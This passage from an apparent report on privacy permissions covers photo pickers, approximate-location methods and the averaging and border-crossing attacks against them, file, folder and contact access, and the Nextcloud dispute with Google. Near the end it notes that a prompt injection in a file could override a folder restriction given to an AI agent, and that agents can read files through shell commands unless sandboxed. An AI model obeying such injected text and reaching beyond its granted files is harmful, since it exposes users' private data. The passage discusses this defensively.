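Soon after the picker's release, developers complained that it removed location data from photos, which some apps need to work. Google said in 2022 that it would consider letting users share this data. Developers were still asking for news in June 2026, when Android Authority's *Google is working to add more granular privacy controls* (2026) reported signs of the feature in the picker's code. Google released it that summer, and Snapseed was the first app to use it. When someone picks a photo in Snapseed, Android now asks whether to include the location.

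Google's photo picker also got search late. In July 2025, PetaPixel's *Android's Photo Picker Is Finally Getting Search* (2025) described search as upcoming, along with a control for jumping to a date. Google's final deadline had passed in May, so some developers had to give up pickers that had search before Google's picker offered it. Android Authority later reported that the search bar had arrived and that the picker now separated albums created by apps from other local albums.

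Google's public reply on custom pickers did not address these gaps. *Prioritize media privacy with Android Photo Picker and build user trust* (van Maaren and Aliabadi Walker, April 2025) acknowledged that some developers used custom pickers to tailor their apps, and advised developers to explain clearly why they needed photos, whichever picker they used. It also quoted a Snap product manager who praised the system picker for combining user control with fast communication. His endorsement shows that a large photo-sharing app could switch, but Google chose the example, and other developers may have had more trouble.

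The embedded picker was a more practical answer because it lets developers keep photo selection on the app's own screen without a custom picker. Droid Life's *Android App Devs Get Access to New Photo Picker* (2026) shows it inside Google Messages, where it sits below the camera button and displays a large preview when the user taps a photo.

Google may add editing to the photo picker. Gangwar and AssembleDebug (2026), in *These Android Photo Picker features could be good news for app devs*, found text in a test version of Android 17 that refers to cropping, flipping and rotating photos before sharing them, but Google has not released the feature. If the app receives only the cropped version, a user could keep the rest of the photo private.

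### Missing adoption figures

Neither Apple nor Google appears to have published how often users choose selected photos over full access. There also seems to be no public count of the apps that gave up broad photo access because of Google's policy.

Google says it prevented 1.3 million apps in 2024 and more than 255,000 in 2025 from getting excessive access to sensitive data. These totals cover all kinds of sensitive data, and Google does not say how many of the apps requested access to photos. The drop could mean that fewer developers requested excessive access, or that Google changed how it counted.

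*Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) compared iPhone apps from before and after Apple began requiring permission for tracking in iOS 14.5. The share that declared a use for the photo library was 65.8% before the change and 66.9% after, so there was no sign that developers were abandoning library access at the time. But a declaration shows only that an app may request access, and the study did not record what users chose.

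Researchers could count how many Android apps removed the photo permissions by checking the apps' manifests. Akanji and colleagues collected manifests from 19.3 million app files released between 2013 and 2025. The count would need a similar collection that extends well past May 2025. Users' choices are harder to study from outside, but the developers of large apps could count how many of their users chose full or partial access.

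## Approximate location

With approximate location, the operating system gives an app the general area a phone is in instead of its exact position. A person can share some photos and keep the rest private, but a phone has only one current position, so the way to share less of it is to make it less precise. Apple added this option in iOS 14, and a year later Google let users choose it for each app in Android 12.

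Berke and Johnson (2026) point out in *Approximate vs Precise* that an exact position can reveal where someone lives, works or worships. There is a multibillion-dollar market for such data. How well approximate location protects people depends on the size of the area and on whether an app can work out the exact position from repeated readings. It is also of little use if apps refuse to work with it.

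### How large the area is

Apple divides the planet into fixed regions, and iOS bases an app's approximate location on the region the phone is in, according to *Approximate vs. precise location in popular location-based services* (Heitmann, Pagotto and Kray, 2024), which draws on Apple's developer material. This coarsens the position by a few kilometres in dense cities and by 10 km or more in the countryside, with a typical radius of about 5 km. Apps receive about four updates an hour. iOS also tries to place people where they would expect to be, such as on the correct side of a nearby national border.

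Heitmann and colleagues report that Android's documentation gives the area of an approximate location as about 3 square kilometres. In *Redefining Location Privacy*, Google employees Clifford and Rulhania (2026) describe the method as a fixed grid of squares 2 km wide. Each square would cover 4 square kilometres, so the two figures don't quite match. The smaller figure may come from a circle 2 km across, which covers about 3.1 square kilometres.

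A fixed area gives users less privacy where fewer people live. In a city with 5,000 residents per square kilometre, an area of 3 square kilometres holds 15,000 people. In countryside with 10 residents per square kilometre, the same area holds 30. An app that also knows the user's age and first name could probably tell which of those 30 people is the user. To include 15,000 people in the countryside, the area would have to cover 1,500 square kilometres, a square nearly 39 km on each side.

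Clifford and Rulhania acknowledge that a rural square on Android's old grid could often contain only a handful of users. For this reason, Android 17 adjusts the size of the area to the local population density. Google has since released Android 17, according to Android Developers.

Barman's *Coarse locations based on population density* added the code for this. It uses S2, a system that divides the globe into nested cells of different sizes. Android looks up the cell size for the phone's surroundings and reports the centre of the cell. Later code, in a copy kept by e Foundation, which develops its own version of Android, lists the average width for each cell size. The smallest cells Android uses for coarsening are about 1.13 km wide, and the next three sizes are 2.25, 5.05 and 9 km.

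The smallest cells cover about 1.3 square kilometres, compared with 4 on the old grid. In the densest places, Android 17 could give apps a more precise location than before, although Clifford and Rulhania mention only the larger rural areas. At 5,000 people per square kilometre, a cell of that size would hold about 6,400 people. The code doesn't show where Android uses each size, because that depends on separate density data.

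Looking up the density takes time, so if the phone has no stored answer for an area, Android uses a default cell size and saves the correct one for later readings. If the default were smaller than the correct size, the first reading in a remote place would reveal more than later ones. Whoever supplies the density data also sets the default. This is usually Google, but Android Authority reports that phone makers can supply their own data, which they would need to do in China. Without density data, Android uses the old grid.

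### Averaging and border crossings

The simplest way to blur a position is to add a random error each time an app requests it. This works for a single reading, but if the app can make repeated requests while the person stays in one place, averaging the readings cancels out the errors. When each reading has an independent error with a spread of s, the average of n readings is off by about s/√n. With a spread of 1 km, 100 readings locate a stationary person to about 100 m. At four readings an hour, an app could collect that many in about three nights at the person's home.

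When a program asked GeoClue, a location service for Linux, for city-level accuracy, GeoClue fetched the precise location and moved it by a random distance, according to the bug report *Adding random offsets to precise location doesn't reduce accuracy given repeated observations*. A program could therefore work out the precise location from repeated readings. Another report, *WiFi location scrambling could hide the location better*, describes an easier attack on positions that GeoClue had found through Wi-Fi. GeoClue changed only the latitude of these positions, and only six results were possible. The true position was exactly halfway between the two outermost results, which were 6 km apart. If all six were equally likely, a program would need nine readings on average to see both outermost results and calculate the true position.

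The second report recommends rounding the position to a grid of 1 km or larger. A stationary phone then reports the same position every time, so averaging many readings reveals no more than a single reading does.

Reporting only a phone's grid cell reveals more when the phone moves. On a mailing list about location in web browsers, Gupta (2008) pointed out that a program can check the position repeatedly and record when it switches from one cell to the next. At that moment the person is on the border between the two cells. If only one road crosses the border, the program can determine exactly where they are.

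Since at least 2012, when Pelly revised the code in *Improve coarse locations*, Android has shifted the true position by a random offset and then rounded the result to a grid. In Pelly's version, the cells were 200 m wide and the offset had a standard deviation of 50 m. Google later raised the default cell width to 2,000 m, as another copy of the code, from e Foundation, shows. Because of the offset, an app that receives a position in a new cell can tell only that the phone is near the border.

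Pelly explains in comments why the offset should change slowly. If Android drew a new offset for every reading, an app could use averaging again near a border. Suppose that 84% of readings fell in the eastern cell. The app could work out that the phone was about 50 m east of the border, because that is the distance at which an error with a standard deviation of 50 m pushes 16% of readings across. If the offset never changed, an app that discovered it could correct for it and detect crossings exactly. Pelly's code therefore keeps the same offset and adjusts it slightly, at most once an hour:

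new offset = √(1 − 0.03²) × old offset + 0.03 × fresh random offset

The square root keeps the standard deviation at 50 m. It also makes the old offset fade more slowly than 3% per update, because each update keeps more than 99.9% of it. About half of the original offset would remain after two months, unless the phone restarted and Android drew a new one. Barman's code for Android 17 still applies a random offset and changes only the rounding.

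Limiting how often apps get a reading also helps to hide where a user crosses a border. Pelly set a minimum of ten minutes between readings. The iPhone provides a reading every 15 minutes, in which time a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 12.5 km, so an app learns little about where the car crossed a border. A person walking at 5 km/h covers only 1.25 km in that time, so the limit hides their crossing point less well.

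Approximate location does not hide a person's routine. An app that receives it for months can learn which cell the person sleeps in and which cell they work in. If 15,000 people live in the first cell and one in a thousand of them works in the second, only 15 people match both.

### Geo-indistinguishability

Counting the people in an area says little about how much an app learns from noisy or repeated readings. Geo-indistinguishability is a mathematical standard for measuring this. It adapts differential privacy, a way of adding noise to data so that the output reveals little about any one input. Let K be a method that turns a true position into a reported one. K meets the standard if, for any two true positions x and x′ and any set Z of possible reports,

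P(K(x) ∈ Z) ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × P(K(x′) ∈ Z)

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between the two positions, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. Two nearby positions must produce any given report with almost the same probability, so an app cannot easily tell them apart. Positions that are further apart are easier to distinguish.

If ε is 0.7 per kilometre, a reported location can be at most about twice as likely from one position as from another 1 km away. For positions 5 km apart, the limit is about 33 times. An app might therefore learn which part of a city someone is in, but not which street.

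The usual way to meet the standard is to add a random error whose probability density falls off exponentially with distance. The average error is then 2/ε, or about 2.9 km in this example, and one report in 20 is more than 6.8 km from the true position. A weather forecast would usually still be useful with that much error, but a list of nearby restaurants might not be. Heitmann and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González, who found that such methods cannot reach some desirable levels of protection without making a service much less useful.

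Under the same formula, protection weakens with repetition. If an app gets ten independent reports of the same position, the limits multiply, and the factor for positions 1 km apart rises from about 2 to about 1,100. A fixed grid fails the standard for every value of ε, because two people a metre apart on either side of a border always produce different reports. But repeated requests from an app don't weaken the grid's protection while the phone is stationary. For someone who spends most of the day at home or at work, this may matter more than the formal guarantee.

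Neither Apple nor Google appears to promise geo-indistinguishability. Heitmann and colleagues complained that neither company's documentation described its method in enough detail for others to reproduce it. Android's code provides most of the missing details of Google's method, but not the density data.

### How apps respond

Many services should need only an approximate location. Heitmann and colleagues summarise a 2013 study in which Micinski, Phelps and Foster tested six Android apps that list nearby places. They rounded the phone's position to grids with spacings from 0.1 to 50 km, in regions with different population densities, then measured how much each list changed and how much further someone would travel if they always chose the first result. Most of the apps still worked adequately with a spacing of 5 to 20 km, coarser than Android's 2 km grid.

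Heitmann and colleagues obtained much worse results in 2022, when they tested popular apps with the phones' own approximate location settings. They chose 36 apps from the German app store charts and tested both the iPhone and Android versions. A researcher used each app with precise location, then cleared its data or reinstalled it and tried the same things with approximate location. Overall, 44.9% of the location functions did not work:

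| Function | Share that did not work |
|---|---|
| Sharing the user's location | 70% |
| Giving a route | 66.7% |
| Recording a place or journey | 55% |
| Calculating distance or travel time | 50% |
| Filling in the user's address | 47.5% |
| Sorting or filtering by distance | 46.2% |
| Finding nearby places | 45.7% |
| Showing the user on a map | 44.9% |
| Giving information about the area, such as weather | 30.7% |

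Some of these failures were unavoidable, since an app can't give walking directions from an unknown starting point, but others could have been prevented. On Android, the weather app wetter.com spent more than a minute trying to add the user's current location without finishing. The food delivery app Lieferando.de lost its whole bottom menu, and what3words showed a map of Bristol to a user in Essen.

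The researchers also checked whether people could complete typical tasks. Under a strict goal, such as finding the nearest pizza restaurant and getting a route to it, 29.7% of tasks succeeded. Under a relaxed goal that accepted any nearby restaurant and didn't require a route, 38.1% succeeded. The relaxed goal is probably closer to what users care about, but most tasks still failed under it.

Android apps did far worse than iPhone apps, accounting for about three-quarters of the failed functions. They also put more pressure on users to give up their precise location. On the iPhone, 75% of apps made no further request for it, compared with 8.3% on Android. Another 41.7% of Android apps asked the user to turn on location services, even though they were already on. Accepting this request always gave the app precise location, but the dialog did not mention this.

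Part of the explanation may be that Android has separate permissions for precise and approximate location. Android Developers' *Approximate location* instructs developers to request both together and check which one the user granted. If the user grants only approximate location, an app that checks only for the precise permission will behave as if the user had refused access. Apple avoided a similar problem with photos by reporting full access to older apps when the user had granted only partial access.

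These figures come from one researcher's tests of a few dozen apps in 2022, soon after Google introduced the choice. Developers may have adapted since, but there seems to be no later systematic test. The closest substitute is an undated opinion piece, 9to5Google's *Android’s ‘Approximate Location’ permission is a good idea that’s been ruined*. In it, Ben Schoon found that nearly every app he tried, including Google's own YouTube TV, refused to work with approximate location. AccuWeather and the McDonald's app were exceptions. His experience is consistent with the 2022 results, but he did not count the apps or select them systematically.

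Schoon suggests letting developers declare that an app cannot work without precise location, in which case Android would not offer the approximate option. He admits that developers could abuse this. In the most popular comment under his article, a reader proposes that Android should not tell apps whether the location they get is precise or approximate, which would stop developers from rejecting approximate location.

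Tests by Heitmann and colleagues show a drawback of hiding from apps that a location is approximate. Of the apps that received an approximate location, 22% still marked the user's position on a map as a single point, in the wrong place. Every app that displayed a street address showed the wrong one. A ride-hailing app that did not know its reading was approximate might send the driver to the centre of a grid cell. An app needs to know how accurate a reading is to use it properly, but knowing this also lets the developer refuse approximate readings. App store rules could discourage refusals, as Google's rules on photo access do, but someone would have to decide which apps need precise location.

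### What people choose

Before Android 12, developers effectively chose between precise and approximate location by requesting one permission or the other. Fu and Lindqvist (2014), in *General Area or Approximate Location?*, surveyed 106 Android users about what the two permissions meant. Most understood "precise" as their exact position and "approximate" as a general area, but they imagined a much larger area than Android used. After the researchers showed them the real accuracy, the number who thought approximate location did not protect them enough doubled.

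Berke and Johnson studied what location access people choose to grant by showing permission dialogs for three imaginary apps to 2,579 Android users in the United States. The wallpaper app didn't need location, the local news app needed only an approximate location, and the ride-sharing app worked best with an exact one.

| App | Precise | Approximate | Don't allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper | 19.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |
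| Local news | 23.9% | 59.2% | 16.9% |
| Ride-sharing | 88.5% | 9.1% | 2.4% |

Of those who allowed access, 90.7% chose precise location for the ride-sharing app and 71.3% chose approximate for the news app. Berke and Johnson conclude that most people understand the difference and choose sensibly when they see the options side by side.

Participants were less careful about whether to share their location at all, and 57.1% allowed the wallpaper app some access. Two-thirds of this group chose approximate location. It isn't clear whether that option protected them, because without it some might have shared their precise location and others might have refused. The experiment can't show how many would have done each, since every participant had the approximate option. If many would have refused, offering approximate location lets unnecessary requests collect more data.

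The researchers also varied the reason each app gave for its request, including some versions that mentioned advertising, but detected no effect on people's choices. Only 32% of participants could correctly identify the reason they had just seen for the ride-sharing app. Participants aged 55 or over had about 28% higher odds of allowing access than those under 35. Among people who allowed access, the older group had about 29% higher odds of choosing precise location.

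People probably choose approximate location less often on a real phone than they did in the experiment. Android and iOS preselect precise location, and people tend to keep defaults, but the experiment's dialogs had no option preselected. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody shared their own location or had to wait for a ride. Everyone saw the wallpaper app first and the ride-sharing app last, which may have helped them notice how the apps' needs differed.

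Both authors work for Google and tested its side-by-side layout. They did not test Apple's dialog, where users turn off precise location with a small control in the corner, so their results cannot show which design works better. Google has since made the precise and approximate options more distinct. 9to5Google reports that the Android 17 test version presents them as checkboxes.

### Approximate location in Chrome

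Until May 2026, Chrome users could either share their precise location with a website or refuse, according to PPC Land's *Chrome on Android now lets users share approximate location with websites* (2026). Google then added an approximate option to Chrome on Android and said it would bring it to desktop computers in the following months. Google's announcement, *Approximate location sharing gives you more control over your location data*, suggests approximate location for local news and weather, and precise location for ordering a delivery or finding the nearest cash machine.

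Android's own location setting applies to the whole browser, so limiting Chrome to approximate location also limits every website that needs an exact position. With the new option, Chrome can keep its precise access and give individual websites only an approximate location, as Android Authority's *Chrome for Android could soon get a new layer of location privacy* (2025) explained while Google was testing it. Users therefore have to trust Chrome with their exact position, much as they trust a photo picker with their whole library.

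Google's announcement does not give the size of the area. PPC Land describes it as a neighbourhood. A proposal for browsers in general, posted on the bug tracker for WebKit (Safari's engine), gives a city as an example. A neighbourhood might have a few thousand residents and a large city several million, so users cannot tell from these descriptions how much protection they get.

Websites also need a way to request only an approximate location. Ji (2026), in *Intent to Prototype*, proposed letting developers specify whether they want a precise or approximate position. WebKit's developers support the proposal. Requests that specify neither would count as precise, so existing websites would keep asking for a precise position until someone updated them.

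Under the proposal, the browser also tells the website whether the position it receives is approximate or precise, as Ji notes in a privacy questionnaire. A map could then draw a circle instead of a misleading point, but a website could also reject approximate positions, as many Android apps do.

A website can already check whether it has location permission before it asks for a position. Browser developers still disagree about whether it should be able to check for approximate permission separately, according to *Approximate Geolocation*, a demonstration that compares the two designs. A separate check could help a developer prepare a suitable page, but it could also let a website demand precise access before the user has tried to do anything.

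### What IP addresses and Wi-Fi reveal

Approximate location limits only what an app or website gets from the phone's location service. Any server the app or website contacts also sees the connection's IP address, which commercial databases match to a place. The match can be poor, and GeoClue's developers switched to blurring a precise location because an IP address alone could give "wildly incorrect results". But an IP address can also place users in the right city, even if they have refused to share any location.

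Android and iOS use nearby Wi-Fi networks to work out where the phone is, and Apple relies on a crowd-sourced record of hotspot locations. An app that could identify these networks could look them up in a similar database and find a more exact position than the user had agreed to share. An operating system therefore has to protect the identities of nearby networks as carefully as the location itself.

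Some apps have a good reason to detect nearby devices, such as setting up a smart plug. Android 12 introduced a separate permission for this, so those apps would not need location access. Schoon found that TP-Link's Kasa app, which controls smart plugs, still required precise location.

People also give their location away directly. Someone who limits a food delivery app to approximate location still has to enter a delivery address.

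## Files, folders and contacts

Unlike a location, a document that someone wants to edit can't be made less exact, so an operating system has to protect files by limiting which ones an app can open and for how long. Access often has to last beyond the moment of selection, because people expect a word processor to reopen last week's letter without making them find it again. An address book divides easily into separate entries, but each entry describes someone other than the person sharing it.

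### Access that outlasts the selection

When someone selects a file, the app usually gets permission to open it and a reference that identifies it. The reference can outlast the permission. For example, a browser-based code editor may still have a reference to the folder its user had open yesterday but have to ask for permission before reading it again.

Android apps open files through the Storage Access Framework, which Google's *Access documents and other files from shared storage* describes. Many Mac apps run in Apple's App Sandbox, which restricts the files they can reach, and Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox* explains how they can gain access to others. Websites in Chrome use the File System Access API, and Google's *Persistent permissions for the File System Access API* explains how long their access lasts. On Linux, Flatpak isolates apps from each other, and its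 *Document portal* describes the component that gives them access to files.

| System | What the app keeps | What survives a restart | Documented way to end access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | An address for the file | The permission, if the app asked Android to keep it | The app releases the permission |
| macOS | A "security-scoped bookmark", a token the app can save | The bookmark, if the app saved it | The app stops using the file |
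| Chrome | A handle in the website's own storage | The handle, plus the permission if the user chose "Allow on every visit" | The user removes access in the browser |
| Flatpak | A path in a virtual folder | Access to any file the user picked in the file chooser | The user types a command |

On Android, an app's permission to open a file normally ends when the phone restarts, but the app can make it persistent. It does this without another prompt, so the user may never learn that the access is permanent. Google gives the example of an image editor that lists the five pictures its user edited most recently. Without persistent permission, the user would have to find those pictures in the picker again after a restart. Android limits how many persistent permissions an app can hold, and the limit was 128 in 2020, according to CommonsWare's *Count Your SAF Uri Persisted Permissions!* (2020). The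 permission also stops working if the user moves or deletes the file, according to CommonsWare's *Scoped Storage Stories* (2019).

A Mac app that saves a bookmark to a file can use it to locate the file the next time the app runs. The app then notifies macOS when it starts and finishes using the file. If the app only needs to read the file again, the developer can make the bookmark read-only.

Bookmarks also help with a problem that Polaris, the Windows powerbox, had when one spreadsheet referred to others. A Mac app can store bookmarks to supporting files inside a project file. Any app with access to the project file can then open the source code, images and other files that the project refers to. This is convenient, but selecting one file can give an app access to others that the user did not select.

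In Chrome, a website's access to files and folders used to end when the user closed its last tab. The browser version of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, remembered recent folders by storing their handles, but users had to approve access again on each visit. Google admits this "gets tiring really quickly". Since version 122, Chrome can offer users returning to a website a choice of "Allow this time", "Allow on every visit" and "Don't allow".

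If the user chooses "Allow on every visit" in Chrome, the website gets lasting access to every file and folder it could previously open, which the prompt lists, and to any files the user later opens on the website. If the user has installed the website as an app, Chrome makes access persistent without showing this prompt. Firefox and Safari do not support the API, according to Google's *The File System Access API*.

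### Taking access back

Chrome's settings list the files and folders each website can open, and the user can revoke access to them one at a time. Google's and Apple's developer guides explain how an app can give up access to a file, but not how a user can revoke it.

Flatpak users can take back an app's access to files, but one user found this difficult. In the forum thread *Flatpak pdf reader has access to all previously opened files*, they report that Okular, a PDF reader, could still open every document they had viewed in it. They worried that malware in one PDF could read the others, some of which contained personal information. When they deleted the documents from Flatpak's virtual folder, the originals disappeared too. Without a backup, they would have lost half a dozen PDFs.

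A reply in the thread explains that Flatpak's file chooser always makes access permanent, while opening a document from the file manager gives the app access only for the current session. To remove permanent access, the user has to enter a command for each document. *Flatpak* (2018) describes a simpler command that removes all of an app's permissions at once, but according to the reply, it does not work properly for documents.

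Other users have objected to permanent access as a default. *Once a file is opened with FileChooser, the permissions remain permanently* (gentoo-root, 2024) gives the example of sending a file through the messaging app Telegram. The file chooser makes this look like sharing the file once, but Telegram can keep reading it, including any later version saved under the same name. Flatpak also keeps the names of files the user has since deleted, so anyone with brief access to the computer could see what the user had sent.

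Defenders of permanent access replied that apps need it to reopen recent files and restore a user's previous session. Most apps also open the file chooser through a general-purpose toolkit, which doesn't let them specify how long they need a file. Changing the default could therefore break existing apps. A project maintainer wrote that permanent access was a design decision and that apps and users expected it, but nobody in the discussion offered data on what users expect.

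gentoo-root proposed that Flatpak keep the list of recent files itself. An app could then reopen a file while it remained on the list and would lose access when it dropped off. For an app that shows ten recent files, this would replace permanent access to hundreds of documents with access to ten. It would not be enough for an app that searches all of a user's past documents.

Better settings could help without breaking any apps. *List document-portal directories permissions in "Applications"*, a request to the developers of the GNOME desktop, suggests showing which folders each app can open, with a "Forget" button beside each folder. The settings would show individual files only as a total, such as "123 files", with one button to forget them all.

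### Folder grants

A person can also give an app access to a whole folder. On both Android and macOS, this includes everything in its subfolders and any files the person adds later, so the app's access can grow without the person making another decision.

Suppose someone gives a note-taking app access to a folder of 20 notes. A month later, they save a scan of their passport in a subfolder. The app can now read the scan, although the person may have been thinking only about where to file it. If they had selected the 20 notes individually, the app could not open the scan, but they would also have to select every new note they created outside the app.

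Folder grants suit code editors, file managers and apps that synchronise files, because they work with groups of files that keep changing. The risk depends on what else the folder contains. A project folder will probably contain little unrelated material, while a general documents folder may contain tax returns and medical letters.

Access to the broadest folders through the picker would be almost equivalent to a capability-wide permission. Since version 11, Android has therefore prevented apps from using the picker to request the top level of the phone's internal storage or of most memory cards. It also blocks requests for the Download folder, where people often keep tickets and bank statements, and for two folders that contain other apps' files.

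These restrictions apply to the picker even when the user has given an app broader access. *Bug 447636* describes the problem in KDE Connect, an app that links phones and computers. With permission for all files, KDE Connect can reach the top level of storage, but only through a different programming interface.

Browsers also block some top-level folders. A website with access to a person's home folder might find login keys like those in Seaborn's example, and other programs' files. If it could write to an operating system folder, it could replace a program that the person later runs. In a file dialog, selecting one of these folders is as easy as selecting a single project, and someone in a hurry might ignore a warning.

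### Reading and writing

A website that can read a folder can leak its contents. If it can also write to the folder, it could destroy or alter the files, for example by encrypting every file and demanding payment for the key, or by adding malicious code to a program the user is developing. A user who opens a folder to view its files has not necessarily agreed to let the website change them.

Chrome therefore asks separately for permission to view files and permission to change them. When someone opens a folder in VS Code, Chrome asks whether the website may view it. If they then edit a file and try to save it, Chrome asks whether the website may make changes. By then they have a better idea why the website needs permission.

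On Android, selecting an existing document gives the app both read and write access, and the app can also delete the document if the service storing it allows this. But if an app creates a file and the user saves it as `confirmation.pdf` in a folder that already has a file with that name, Android names the new one `confirmation(1).pdf` instead of replacing the old one.

On a Mac, the developer decides in advance whether the app can only read the files a user selects or can also change them. Flatpak has separate permissions to read a document, change it, delete it and share access with another app.

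### Scoped storage and all-files access

Google introduced scoped storage in Android 10 to stop apps from reading most of the phone's shared storage by default. An app can still freely use its own storage area, but it normally has to ask the user to select a file or folder before it can open other apps' documents. Photos, videos and music have their own permissions and programming interface, MediaStore.

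Some apps cannot work this way. An antivirus app, for example, has to scan files that the user would never think to select. Android 11 added a special permission for these apps, called all-files access, which Google restricts in the Play Store. Google's *Use of all files access (MANAGE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE) permission* allows it for file managers, backup apps, antivirus apps and apps that manage documents. Apps for searching a phone, encrypting its files or moving them to a new phone may also qualify.

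As with broad photo access, the developer must show that the app's core function depends on the permission and pass a review. Google does not allow the permission for features where the user selects individual files, or for apps that need only photos and other media. Google may make a temporary exception if the alternatives would seriously damage an important feature.

### Nextcloud's dispute with Google

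Nextcloud is a German company whose software lets people and organisations run their own cloud storage. Its Android app can automatically upload files from a phone. In September 2024, Google rejected an update to the app and told the company to remove all-files access or use the Storage Access Framework or MediaStore instead.

Nextcloud says it appealed several times and received only standard replies. It eventually removed the feature to release bug fixes. For months, users who installed the app from Google Play could upload only photos and videos. heise online's *Nextcloud developers* reports that around 800,000 users were affected.

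In May 2025, Nextcloud accused Google, which has its own cloud storage service, of abusing its control of the store to weaken a competitor. Nextcloud complained that apps from Google and other large companies still had all-files access, and said Google had never previously raised security concerns about the Nextcloud app. On 15 May, after the complaint became public, Google offered to restore the permission.

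Google had cited security concerns and pointed to more private alternatives. It did not answer questions from the editors of heise online, a German technology publication. The publication's *Google gives in* concluded that Google's reasons for withdrawing and later restoring the permission were unclear.

Nextcloud was right that MediaStore could not replace all-files access, because MediaStore handles only media. Nextcloud's objection to the Storage Access Framework was weaker. It described the framework as a way to share its own files with other apps, but an app can also use the framework to ask the user for access to a folder. Nextcloud could probably have used this to keep automatic uploads from a documents folder.

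But it could not have offered the same feature, because Android's picker doesn't let users select the Download folder or the top level of storage. Users would also have had to select other folders one by one. In *An interesting tidbit about Google restricting all file access permissions on Android*, a user of Syncthing, another file-synchronisation app, complains that this makes it very difficult to synchronise several folders.

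Google's current rules seem to support Nextcloud's case, because they allow all-files access for backup apps that need to read several folders automatically, which is close to what Nextcloud's app does. The rejection could have been a reviewer's mistake, which is consistent with Google reversing it. Nextcloud's account shows that the rejection harmed a competitor, but not that Google intended the harm.

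The dispute also shows that a store's rules can block a permission the operating system allows. Android could still give Nextcloud all-files access, and the company continued to offer the full version through another store, F-Droid. Google Play's rule prevented the Google Play version from asking for the permission, so its users could not grant it.

### Selecting contacts

An app that sends one invitation needs only one phone number or email address, but Android apps have traditionally had to request permission to read the whole address book, which may also contain birthdays, home addresses and notes. Walker (2026) acknowledges in *Contact Picker* that this often gave apps more data than they needed.

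Android 17 has a new contact picker that limits which contacts an app receives and which details it gets about them. Android Authority reported while the picker was in development that an app could specify which fields it needed, such as phone numbers, and how many contacts the user could select. If someone selects a friend to invite by text message, the app can get the friend's number without their birthday or address.

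Apple made a similar change in iOS 18, released in 2024, but its version can give apps lasting access to selected contacts. In the permission prompt, the user first decides whether the app may access contacts at all, and then whether to share all of them or only some.

Developers can also add Apple's Contact Access Button to their app's search screen. If someone searches for a friend whose contact details the app cannot yet access, the button shows the matching entry from the phone's address book. Tapping the button gives the app ongoing access to that contact, unlike picking a photo in the iPhone's photo picker.

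Google is using its store rules to make developers adopt the Android picker. In April 2026, Google told developers on the Android Developers Blog to remove the broad contacts permission from apps that target Android 17 if those apps use it only for features such as sharing or inviting. As with photos, developers who still need broad access must explain why in a declaration, and a custom picker is not a sufficient reason.

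Google first planned to enforce the rule from 28 October 2026 but now gives the date as 27 January 2027. The rule will take time to reach most users because the new picker does not work on Android 16 or earlier.

### Data about other people

Google treats all contacts as personal and sensitive data, but the people in an address book have no say in whether it is shared. If someone with 400 contacts shares only one, the narrower permission protects the other 399 people. The person selected still has no say and may never learn that the app has their number.

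People also appear in many address books. Suppose 100 users of an app have the same person's number, and each independently has a 5% chance of sharing it. The chance that none of them shares it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Selecting contacts individually greatly reduces how much data each user shares, but an app with many users may still learn almost everyone's number.

Limited access to contacts also makes it harder for new social networks to compete. People have little use for a network where they can't find their friends, so many networks compare users' address books to suggest connections. Established networks collected contact lists when phones offered only full access or none, and they can keep using those lists and the connections they built from them. A new competitor has to start with the few contacts each user selects.

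Sharing only some contacts could make a social network miss many friendships. If two friends each share a random fraction f of their contacts, the chance that at least one shares the other's contact is 1 − (1 − f)². When both share 10%, the network finds only 19% of such friendships. If either shares everything, it finds all of them. In practice, people would probably select close friends first, so the network would miss fewer of the connections that matter most to them.

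The reply on privacy grounds is that new networks are not entitled to collect this data just because established ones had access to it. Many people in the uploaded address books never joined the network or agreed to share their number with it. New networks can also grow through invitations and usernames. On an iPhone, a user who wants to find all their friends can still share every contact.

Limited access protects people in users' address books, but it probably also helps established networks, which already have old contact lists. Phone permissions cannot remove that advantage because they control only future access. Requiring established networks to delete the old lists would reduce the advantage without exposing more people's data, although the connections users had already made would remain.

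Developers of new networks can still apply for access to the whole address book under Google's policy, which lists friend matching as a common reason to need it. This partly answers the objection. But Google decides whether a developer's explanation is good enough, and Nextcloud's experience shows how much can depend on that decision. Google's declaration form also lists AI-driven personal assistants, because a command such as "Send an email to" could refer to anyone in the address book.

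## What agents can be granted in files and online accounts

The simplest way to give an agent a document is to attach it to a chat. As with a photo picker, the person selects a file and the agent's developer receives a copy. For longer jobs, people usually give the agent access to a folder on their computer or connect it to an online account. Most permissions for online accounts still cover everything of one kind, as the old phone permissions did, although several services now offer narrower ones.

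### Folders on a computer

Telling an agent to work only in a certain folder doesn't restrict its access. The instruction is text for the model to read, and a prompt injection in one of the folder's files could override it. The agent could also access files outside the folder by mistake.

A stronger method is to put the limit in the tool that opens files. If the tool's code refuses every path outside the chosen folder, it won't open a file there even if an attacker persuades the model to request it. But many coding agents can also run programs, so an agent could still print the file with the `cat` command unless something restricts that command too.

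A sandbox closes this gap because the operating system applies the limit to every program the agent starts. The coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, both offer one. In 2025, their default settings mostly confined writing to the project folder but let commands read much of the rest of the disk, which protects files elsewhere from damage but doesn't keep them private.

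In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) described a test version of Copilot Actions, an agent that operates programs on a person's Windows 11 PC. The agent runs under its own Windows account, so Windows can give it different file permissions from the user's and record its actions separately. It gets access to some of the user's standard folders, along with anything that every account on the computer can open. Polaris, the powerbox for Windows XP, also used restricted accounts, but it gave each application only the document the user had opened.

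Microsoft's documentation at first implied that an agent could read six standard folders (Desktop, Documents, Downloads, Music, Pictures and Videos) as soon as the user turned on the experimental agent features. After journalists asked, Microsoft said it was adding a separate consent step, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025). The new step makes granting access more deliberate, but the folders are still broad. Android's picker, by contrast, doesn't let people give an app access to the Download folder.

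### Roots in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024. The agent's application is the client and connects to servers that supply tools. A server can run on the person's computer or online.

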